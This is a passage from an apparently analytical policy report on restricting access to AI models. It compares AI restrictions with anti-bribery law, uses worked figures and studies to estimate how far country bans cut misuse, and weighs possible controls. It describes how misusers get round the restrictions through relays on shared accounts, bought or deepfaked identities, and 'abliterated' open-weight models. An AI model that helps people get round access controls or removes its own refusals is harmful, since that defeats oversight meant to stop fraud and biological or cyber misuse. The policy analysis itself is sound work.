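|---|---|---|
| None | 310 | 69% |
| Outside models are 90% as effective | 430 | 57% |
| Cheap relays attract 400 new misusers | 630 | 37% |
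| Both of these | 750 | 25% |
| Those who give up would have caused 0.2 units each, and the rest 1.8 | 558 | 44% |

Better outside models weaken the result less than new misusers do. With the original figures, it would take more than 860 new relay customers to eliminate the restriction's benefit.

But the new misusers should be counted only if the restriction brought them in, and most of the relays' discount would exist even if no country were barred. Restrictions may still have helped the trade grow by giving it many ordinary customers. If restrictions account for 100 of the 400 newcomers, the remaining harm is 390, a fall of 61%.

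The last row of the table matters most for judging real restrictions. Total harm before the restriction is still 1,000 units, but the people who give up are assumed to be the least dangerous. The same number of people stop as in the first row, but harm falls by 44% instead of 69%.

Tests of relays give some idea of how realistic the 80% is. On science and mathematics questions, average accuracy through the three relays that Zhang and colleagues audited was 2.6, 6.5 and 9.8 percentage points lower than through official access. On medical and legal questions, it was 15 to 17 points lower. Some individual gaps were larger, such as 40 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro at one relay on a hard mathematics competition. Someone who uses a relay to write scam messages probably keeps most of a model's value, but someone who needs long chains of reasoning might lose much more than a fifth. The 50% for outside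 models is more speculative because it varies so much from task to task.

### When an average misleads

The calculation assumes that a model half as good allows half as much harm. That is reasonable for scam messages, because a clumsier message still deceives some people. But some harms require a minimum level of capability, and a model below that level contributes nothing to them.

Suppose an attack works only with a model at least 70% as effective as the original. The 200 relay customers can still carry it out but the 300 users of the outside model cannot, so the restriction stops 80% of the attackers. If outside models improve from 50% to 90%, all 500 can carry it out and the restriction stops only half. The average falls modestly, from 69% to 57%, while the number of capable attackers more than doubles. Policymakers who watched the average would get little warning, because the number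 of capable attackers stays at 200 until outside models reach 70% and then jumps to 500.

For some knowledge about biological weapons, models outside a restriction may already be good enough that the restriction achieves very little. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes tests that OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the open-weight model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models at the time did about as well. Someone who needed only that level of help would have lost almost nothing by switching to one of these models if barred from the closed one. The result does not show that the help was enough to make a weapon. Closed models have also improved since then, so restricting a newer one could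 still withhold abilities that no open-weight model has.

Counting prevented attempts can also mislead when a single success would be catastrophic. Suppose that 1,000 people attempt such an attack, each with a 1% chance of success. At least one success is almost certain. A restriction that stops 800 of them leaves an 87% chance of at least one:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A restriction that stops four-fifths of attempts to cause a catastrophe may do little to reduce the danger if the model makes each attempt fairly likely to succeed, because the few people who get round it can be enough to cause the catastrophe. If there would otherwise be about 1,000 attempts, each with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the same restriction cuts the overall risk from about 10% to 2%, nearly in proportion to the attempts it stops. A restriction that some people can get round is therefore most useful against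 catastrophes that are very hard to cause even with the model.

### Determined users and added cost

Much of the disagreement about access restrictions concerns which users give up when they are blocked. Qian holds that "access blockage rarely stops determined users". On this view, a block raises the cost of access, which creates a profitable market for anyone who can lower it again. China's internet censorship led to a trade in VPNs, and identity checks led to a trade in borrowed and faked identities. When the Worldcoin project began verifying people by iris scan, dealers sold scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. If a relay split $30 among 30 customers sharing one verified account, each would pay a dollar.

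On the opposing view, determined users get through, but many people aren't that determined. Cost, unreliability and delay deter them, and delay also gives defenders time. Qian agrees that blocks raise the cost, so the two sides differ mainly over how large the increase is and how many people it deters.

Two studies of early restrictions on ChatGPT support Qian, at least for ordinary users. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs of ChatGPT in scientific papers posted online before publication. To train a program to recognise it, they had ChatGPT polish thousands of older abstracts and compared the results with the originals, which showed that ChatGPT favoured words such as "delve". They estimated that by August 2023 scientists had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of papers, and that use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI barred access than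 elsewhere.

More than 80% of the papers from barred countries came from China, where few scientists speak English as a first language. Scientists there had more reason to want ChatGPT's help with papers in English, so their use might have been even higher without the restriction. Bao and colleagues therefore compared Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and again found more use in the barred countries. The gap also appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the public, so a domestic substitute is unlikely to explain it.

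This is strong evidence that the restriction did not keep scientists away from ChatGPT. But a scientist needs only a few minutes with a chatbot to polish an abstract, and could ask a colleague abroad to do it, while an attacker who needs a model for weeks has to maintain access. OpenAI's controls at the time also required little more than a phone number and internet address from a permitted country.

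Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, measured how long a block delayed people. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT at the start of April 2023. They followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site for storing and publishing code. In the first two working days of the ban, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation became about half as likely to release a new version of their software, relative to those in Austria and France. Over the next three working days there was no clear difference. Searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose in Italy.

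The paper describes this as a fall of about 50% in output, which overstates the result. It found no clear change in the programmers' total activity or in two other measures, and none at all among programmers who listed no organisation. Any disruption from the ban ended within days. A VPN can defeat this kind of block, and a delay of two working days is almost useless to defenders.

Evidence about people who cause harm is more mixed. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied "booters", websites that charge as little as a few dollars a month to knock chosen targets offline by flooding them with traffic. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of the 48 largest booters, about half of those in operation. Twenty-five came back under new addresses, typically within a day. This part of the evidence looks like Qian's account of relays, in which operators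 replace whatever the authorities remove.

However, a slight inconvenience was enough to lose most of the sites' visitors. The revived sites attracted 80% to 90% less traffic than the originals had, even though they looked much the same and their operators announced the new addresses in chat channels. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%.

Yet within about six weeks the number of attacks had recovered. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had no clear effect on the number of attacks, and every site seized that time reappeared. Vu and colleagues suggest that a smaller and more committed group of users remained after the first round. They also point to new booters, which may have served customers who had left the old ones. The two largest surviving booters accounted for more than half of the attacks that such sites reported, so anyone who wanted to continue could still find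 a service. Even the six-week drop may overstate the effect of the first seizures, because attacks often decline around Christmas.

Booter customers differ from the people AI restrictions most need to stop. Police believe many are minors, and some customers think the service is legal. They resemble the casual buyers of celebrity images from Storm-2139 more than a fraud ring or a state laboratory. If even they could restore the volume of attacks within weeks, professionals could presumably do so faster, provided an equally good alternative existed.

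Qian's argument holds only under that condition. Booters are interchangeable, and so are most models for someone who wants to polish an abstract or write a scam message. Restrictions on those uses probably deter some casual misusers and delay the rest only briefly. In wider research on crime, Guerette and Bowers observed displacement in only about a quarter of the cases they examined, so some misusers may not switch models. But switching models is easier than finding a new place to burgle.

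For tasks that only the best closed models can do, even a determined attacker has to find a relay with access to the model, which vetting makes difficult, or wait months for an open-weight model that can do the same. Software companies can use that time to fix flaws, but a laboratory that screens orders for dangerous genetic material can't fix the underlying biology. The same delay may therefore protect people much less against a virus than against a computer attack.

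## Measures aimed at intermediaries

Bribery law has long dealt with firms that pay bribes through intermediaries, mainly by holding the firm responsible for its agents, even those in countries that have not joined the Convention. This works when the firm gains from the bribe and prosecutors can reach it. With AI intermediaries, one or both of these conditions are often not met.

### Responsibility for a third party's bribe

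The Convention leaves each member country to write its own law on bribes paid through intermediaries. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council for Further Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (2009, revised 2021) calls for laws that prevent a company from escaping responsibility by paying through a third party of any nationality, or by merging or restructuring afterwards. Under such a law, Germany can punish a German firm whose Vietnamese distributor bribed a hospital, even if Vietnam does nothing about the distributor. The Recommendation isn't legally binding, but the working group monitors how member countries apply it.

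Prosecutors often struggle to prove what the firm knew. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the 1977 statute applied in the Bio-Rad case, forbids paying anyone "while knowing" that some of the money will go to bribe a foreign official. Under 15 U.S.C. § 78dd–2, the section covering American residents and most unlisted companies, awareness of a "high probability" counts as knowledge unless the person actually believes otherwise. This covers a manager who suspects a bribe and avoids asking, but not one who honestly trusts a crooked agent. Companies can be fined up to $2 million. Individuals can be fined up to $100,000, which their employer may not pay, and imprisoned for up to five years.

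Under British law, it largely doesn't matter whether a company knew about a bribe. Under section 7 of the *Bribery Act 2010*, a company commits an offence if a person associated with it pays a bribe to win business for it. Anyone who performs services for the company can count as associated, including an agent or a subsidiary. The company has a defence if it can prove that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent such bribes. The offence also covers foreign companies that do part of their business in the United Kingdom. A Taiwanese manufacturer with a branch in Manchester could be guilty because of a Vietnamese agent's bribe, although neither Taiwan nor Vietnam has joined the Convention.

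Suppose a firm pays a Vietnamese consultant $50,000 to help win a hospital contract and asks no questions. The consultant gives half the money to the hospital's director. American prosecutors would have to show that the firm's managers were aware of a high probability of a bribe, perhaps because the fee was so large. British prosecutors would have to show only that the consultant was working for the firm and paid the bribe to win it business. The firm would then have to prove that it had taken adequate precautions.

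The OECD recommends that companies investigate agents before hiring them and keep checking afterwards, describe the work in the contract, and pay no more than the work is worth. Where appropriate, it also recommends reserving the right to inspect the agent's books and to end the contract over a bribe. A check on pay is meant to catch arrangements like Bio-Rad's, in which the distributor's discount covered bribes as well as the cost of distribution. But the head of Bio-Rad's Vietnam office proposed that arrangement, so a check run by the same office would not have stopped it.

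There is little evidence of how well these laws work against intermediaries. British firms in Vietnam were less likely to pay bribes themselves after the Bribery Act, but section 7 matters most for bribes paid by others, and some of those firms may have paid through agents instead. Firms from countries with active enforcement were more likely to use Vietnamese subcontractors, which suggests that many managers still thought an agent reduced their risk.

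One case shows how liability can work when prosecutors have jurisdiction over a company or its agent. *Anti-corruption enforcement and compliance* (Segall, Drew and Sawyer, 2026) describes how an Indian subsidiary of the American insurer Liberty Mutual used intermediaries to pay $1.47 million in bribes to state-owned banks in return for customer referrals. Liberty Mutual reported the scheme in 2024, while still investigating it. American prosecutors brought no charges, but the company gave up almost $4.7 million in profits and agreed to supervise payments to third parties more closely.

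In another case, a customs broker admitted paying more than $10 million in bribes to Mexican officials on behalf of Scoular, an American agricultural company. The broker went to prison for a year and a half, and Scoular agreed in July 2026 to pay $10 million. Prosecutors could punish this intermediary because he ran a business in Texas as well as one in Mexico.

### The pause in American enforcement

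On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to open no new cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days, arguing that enforcement made American companies less competitive. The department issued new guidelines in June and lifted the pause early. Under the guidelines, prosecutors are to limit the burden on American companies abroad and concentrate on bribery that harms US interests.

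According to WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026), the Justice Department brought seven actions in 2025, two of them against companies, and the SEC brought none. That was the lowest total since the law firm began counting in 2010. In *A Year Later* (2026), Nephew concludes that the pause and staff cuts weakened American enforcement. Segall and colleagues stress that prosecutions continued, but add that some of the later cases came from investigations begun before 2025. WilmerHale's counts support Nephew's conclusion, at least on the amount of enforcement in 2025.

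Other countries have not followed the United States. In *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, Kozlov (2026) sees Europe as committed to anti-corruption rules even without American involvement. Australian and Brazilian authorities resolved long-running foreign bribery investigations in October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026).

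The pause is a poor test of whether prosecution drives firms to use intermediaries. If it does, American firms should have started paying more bribes directly once the threat of prosecution fell. But the pause lasted only four months, and a manager who paid a bribe during it could still be prosecuted under a later government.

The president's reasoning shows how displacement can weaken support for a rule. A government that believes foreign rivals are winning business through bribery has a reason to stop punishing its own firms for it. American AI companies could likewise argue that barring Chinese customers only sends them to Moonshot, and a future government could agree and abandon the restriction even if the leakage rate is below 1.

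### Who would answer for an AI intermediary

A firm gains when its agent bribes an official, so the threat of punishment gives the firm a reason to choose agents carefully. Anthropic, by contrast, gains little when a fraudster reaches Claude through a relay, and may be losing money on the account. The fraudster is already liable for the fraud, but the police may not be able to find them.

A British-style offence would fit misuse for hire much better. The French agency that ran fake news sites did so for the benefit of its clients. A law could make such clients responsible for the agency's actions unless they had taken adequate steps to prevent them. That would remove some of the deniability the clients were paying for, whichever model the agency used.

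Holding a relay responsible for its customers' misuse is harder under the American test. Suppose that 1% of a relay's 500 customers are swindlers. The operator isn't aware of a high probability that any particular customer is a swindler. Yet if each customer independently has a 1% chance of being one, the chance that the relay serves at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The operator's liability would therefore depend on whether the legal test applied to a single customer or to the business as a whole. A test applied to the whole business would also make most banks and telephone companies liable, so the law would need something like the British defence of adequate procedures. Relays that keep no record of their customers' identities would struggle to use that defence.

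Legislators could instead place the duty on providers and authorised cloud companies. These have offices, assets and lawyers in member countries, so courts can easily enforce it against them. But a company that risks a large penalty for one customer's misuse may refuse whole groups of legitimate customers, much as Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 in June.

### Six controls and how they fail

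The existing and proposed controls on AI access affect different routes.

| Control | What it requires | Route it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership rules | The provider finds out who controls a customer | Direct or cloud purchase through foreign subsidiaries |
| Identity checks | Account holders show a document and their face | Direct purchase, and the accounts that relays use |
| Duties on resellers and cloud companies | Companies with a contract verify whom they serve | Authorised clouds and rented chips |
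| Closing relay accounts | The provider detects shared or resold accounts | Relays |
| Shared alerts | Providers warn each other about offenders | Moves from one provider to another |
| Penalties abroad | Authorities or courts reach operators in other countries | Relays and sellers of stolen access |

**Ownership rules.** Anthropic's rule follows the same principle as the OECD's advice that restructuring shouldn't let a company escape liability. The rule should work best against established companies, whose owners appear in public registers and whose lawyers worry about breaking contracts. It fails if an independent software firm in a permitted country uses Claude to write code for a barred company, because the barred company doesn't own the firm. A provider could extend its rule to work done on behalf of barred companies, as the November chip rule does for computing power, but it could rarely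 tell from a request for code who had commissioned the work.

**Identity checks.** These establish that a face matches a document but not who will use the account afterwards. Qian reports that AI tools can produce convincing false documents, and that criminals have used deepfakes, or synthetic images of a person, to pass remote checks. Relays' suppliers can also pay real people to take part. The cost to a relay's customers depends on how long each account survives:

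monthly cost per customer = price of an identity × accounts used per month ÷ customers per account

Suppose that an identity costs $30 and 30 customers share each account. If an account lasts a month, the identity check adds $1 to each customer's monthly cost. If Anthropic closes accounts after three days, the relay needs ten identities a month and the added cost rises to $10. If it closes them after one day, the added cost is $30, more than a Claude Pro subscription. Identity checks alone are therefore a weak barrier, but they could become a significant one if the provider closes resold accounts quickly and refuses to verify the same person again.

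**Duties on resellers and cloud companies.** A provider could apply the OECD's advice on agents to the companies it authorises to sell its models. It could require them to verify their customers, reserve the right to audit the companies, and end the contract if they broke the rules. It could also ask them to attach a separate code to each customer's requests, so that it could connect one person's requests without learning their name. The forwarding programs tested by Sun and colleagues did not allow this by default. A price far below the provider's own would be a warning sign, as an unusually high commission is in a bribery investigation.

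These duties don't apply to relays, which have no contract to lose. They also cost honest resellers money, which makes relays look cheaper. A provider that relies on a cloud company to monitor requests must trust that company to look for and report misuse, even though the company earns money from every customer it keeps.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making such checks compulsory. American cloud companies would have to verify the identity of foreign customers, require their foreign resellers to do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with hacking. The rule would reach intermediaries abroad through their American suppliers, as the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act reaches a Vietnamese distributor through the American firm that hired it.

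The November 2026 chip rule does something similar for very large customers. Shipping a chip is plainly an export, so the department could set conditions on who would use it remotely without first settling whether remote use is also an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which was before Congress in June, would cover remote access directly. Neither the rule nor the bill is designed to find a swindler who rents a few chips under a false name.

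**Closing relay accounts.** Relays replace closed accounts quickly, so a provider may do better to raise the relays' costs by cutting free credit or making subscriptions less generous. But honest newcomers would then lose free credit and heavy subscribers would pay more, while relays that use stolen accounts would be barely affected.

**Shared alerts.** Suppose an offender uses four providers in turn, and each takes a month to close the account. Without alerts, the offender gets four months of use. If the first provider warns the others and they recognise the offender, that falls to one month. But they may not recognise someone who signs up with a new name, card and internet address. An offender can also move to a provider outside the group that shares alerts.

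**Penalties abroad.** Prosecuting defendants abroad can take years. In April 2013, American authorities announced charges against four former executives of BizJet, an aircraft maintenance company, over bribes in Latin America. Interpol and Panama's border service arrested the last defendant, a former sales manager, in May 2026, and he pleaded guilty that October, according to Morrison Foerster. Panama helped even though it has not joined the Convention, so other non-member countries may too. But the case took 13 years, and a relay can replace an account within hours.

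An operator in Beijing may never face an American court, but authorities could have more success against the businesses it depends on. Relays that serve Chinese customers take payment through WeChat and Alipay, which are Chinese, but the English-language relays that Wu and colleagues found accepted credit cards or PayPal. Payment companies in member countries could refuse to serve those relays. Hosting companies might also cut the relays off, especially after a security firm such as Team Cymru had sent them the relays' addresses, because they could no longer claim ignorance.

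### What could slow the spread of open weights

The controls on relays do not affect open weights that people have already downloaded. The remaining options concern future releases and the computing power needed to run the largest models.

A developer has the most influence before it publishes a model. It could keep a dangerous model closed, or delay publication until software companies had used it to find and fix flaws. It could also leave dangerous biological material out of the training data, so that a user who removed the model's refusals would get less help from it in causing biological harm. Someone could later add the missing material by fine-tuning, but would have to obtain it first. Each of these choices has drawbacks for the developer, and a rival may publish a similar model anyway.

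Controls on computing power can reach some people who run existing models. At late November's price, the eight chips needed to run K3 cost about $42,000 a month to rent. A rule that made chip owners identify customers who spend that much could help investigators trace a fraud ring that ran its own copy. The threshold in the November rule is far too high for this, because it is meant to catch companies that train models. A lower threshold would cover many ordinary businesses, and chip owners can know a customer's name without knowing what the customer is doing. It also wouldn't affect people who run small models on their own computers.

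Hosting companies are easier to regulate than private users. A government could require a company that sells access to open-weight models to look for misuse, as AWS already does on its own service. It could also require sites that distribute models to take down versions altered so that they no longer refuse requests. These rules would mostly stop casual misusers, because committed ones could use a host in another country or a copy they had saved.

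### Which countries would have to agree

Crippa, Malesky and Picci recommend bringing more countries into the Anti-Bribery Convention. If firms from non-member countries replace those that stop bribing, each major trading country that joins leaves fewer firms that can replace them. The OECD also asks non-member countries that are major exporters and foreign investors to join. But membership alone would not be enough, because bribery in Vietnam fell only among firms whose home governments enforced the rules.

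An agreement on AI could be much smaller because few countries control the important parts of the supply.

| Country | What it could restrict | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The leading closed models, Nvidia's chips and the largest cloud companies | Fear of losing customers to foreign rivals |
| China | The strongest open-weight models, and relay operators who live there | Its developers gain users by publishing, and some may gain from distillation |
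| Malaysia, Singapore and other hosts of data centres | Chips rented to foreign companies | Loss of investment |
| France and other countries with capable developers | Their own developers' open-weight releases | Support for open models as an alternative to American ones |

The United States and China matter most to any agreement. One without China could make relays harder to run, but Chinese developers could still publish substitutes.

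For open weights, the benefit of wider membership can come in jumps. Suppose three developers publish models that are 6, 8 and 14 months behind the best closed model. The leakage rates below apply the earlier formula over two years and assume that every blocked attacker switches as soon as an equally capable open-weight model appears.

| Developers that stop publishing | Gap to the best remaining open-weight model | Leakage rate |
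|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 0.75 |
| The one 8 months behind | 6 months | 0.75 |
| The one 6 months behind | 8 months | 0.67 |
| Both | 14 months | 0.42 |

A developer that stops alone loses its users for very little gain in safety, and possibly none, so it has good reason to wait until its closest rivals agree to stop too. The leading open-weight developers are all in China, so one government could in principle bind them all. This makes an agreement simpler to negotiate, but it also means that government could prevent one.

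China might cooperate more readily on restricting relays than on limiting open weights. Its security ministry already warns against relays, and cheap access to Claude through them takes customers from Chinese developers. A limit on open weights would hurt those developers directly. The two governments might still agree on a narrow limit, such as not publishing models that give substantial help in making a dangerous virus, because an epidemic could reach both countries.

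Such a limit on publishing weights would be easier to monitor than a ban on bribery, because bribes are paid in secret. But by the time a breach was visible, it would be too late to reverse. Inspectors would therefore need to test models before release, and developers would have to give them access.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signers and notes that others could still join. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine governments, but omits Japan's Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French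 developer Mistral appear on both lists.

Signatory developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation where appropriate. They also promise to be able to shut down models "within their control", as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. This doesn't cover weights that others have already downloaded.

In the declaration, developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration" (editing an open-weight model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests) and the importance of dealing with it while preserving the benefits of open models. They don't promise any particular measure. One signer, Hugging Face, runs a large public site for sharing models, so it could take down altered versions without waiting for governments to reach an agreement.

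The signers commit to sharing information about serious incidents, including cyber incidents. They have not yet decided whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help or what it would cover. A large attack carried out through a relay might lead to a warning, but a relay that sells cheap access to students presumably would not. The text does not require anyone to identify customers, stop resale or bar users in any country. Governments recognise a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, and this could one day lead to rules for intermediaries.

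The missing signatures are a larger weakness. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. Neither list of companies includes Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. It sets no common limits on risk and has no equivalent of the OECD working group to review what each signer has done. If enforcement matters as much for AI as it did for bribery in Vietnam, the declaration will do little to reduce displacement until governments turn it into rules.

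### What stricter controls cost

Most people affected by a restriction would never have misused the model. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser, and a check flags 90% of misusers and 0.1% of everyone else. Out of a million accounts, it would flag 90 misusers and about 1,000 other people, so about 92% of those flagged would be innocent. If providers automatically share the results, those 1,000 people could lose access to every participating provider's models at once. Human review before an alert goes out would reduce the number of innocent people affected, but it would also give misusers more time.

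Country bans shut out far more ordinary users because they don't try to distinguish between users. Scientists lose help with writing and analysis, and small companies lose tools that their competitors abroad can use. Some of these users turn to relays and get worse results. A researcher who unknowingly tests a substitute model may publish findings about the wrong one. The bans also exclude employees of foreign-owned companies in permitted countries, who have no say in who owns their employer.

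Identity checks create a further risk because somebody has to store the results. A customer can replace a stolen password or bank card but not a face. Anthropic's customers must also trust the outside company that holds the images to keep them secure. Closer monitoring creates a similar risk, because when a cloud company keeps requests for staff to review, a thief or a dishonest employee may be able to read them too.

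The trade in verified identities can also harm people who have never used Claude. If every account needed a different verified person, a relay network with 20,000 accounts, like the one Anthropic found, would need the faces and documents of 20,000 people. Qian warns that criminals could reuse an identity collected for this purpose to open fraudulent bank accounts, invent employment records or make deepfakes. The person it belongs to, often someone poor whom an agent paid a small sum, could face the legal consequences. Stricter checks could make relays more expensive but also increase the demand for such identities.

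A restriction can also make the remaining misuse harder to detect. Suppose that 100 misusers have direct accounts and the provider detects 80 of them. After it introduces a restriction, 50 give up, 30 move to relays and 20 move to open-weight models. If the provider detects only 20% of misusers behind relays and none who use open-weight models, the number of misusers falls from 100 to 50, but the number who go undetected rises from 20 to 44.

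| | Misusers | Detected | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: direct accounts | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| After: relays | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| After: open-weight models | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| After: total | 50 | 6 | 44 |

Misuse has halved, but undetected misuse has more than doubled. If the split between relays and open weights stayed the same, about 78 of the 100 misusers would have to give up before undetected misuse fell below its original level. The increase in undetected misuse matters most if the provider usually detects misuse early enough to prevent harm, because driving misusers away then loses the chance to stop them.

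Gomes proposes supervised alternatives in response to this problem. A provider could offer people in barred countries a less capable model under close monitoring instead of refusing them. Ordinary customers who accepted the offer would no longer pay relays or make misusers among the relays' customers harder to detect. But some ordinary customers would still choose relays for their discounts, and Anthropic's concerns about distillation and about Chinese companies' legal duties to the state would remain. The offer would therefore suit older models best, since open-weight models can already do much of what those models do.
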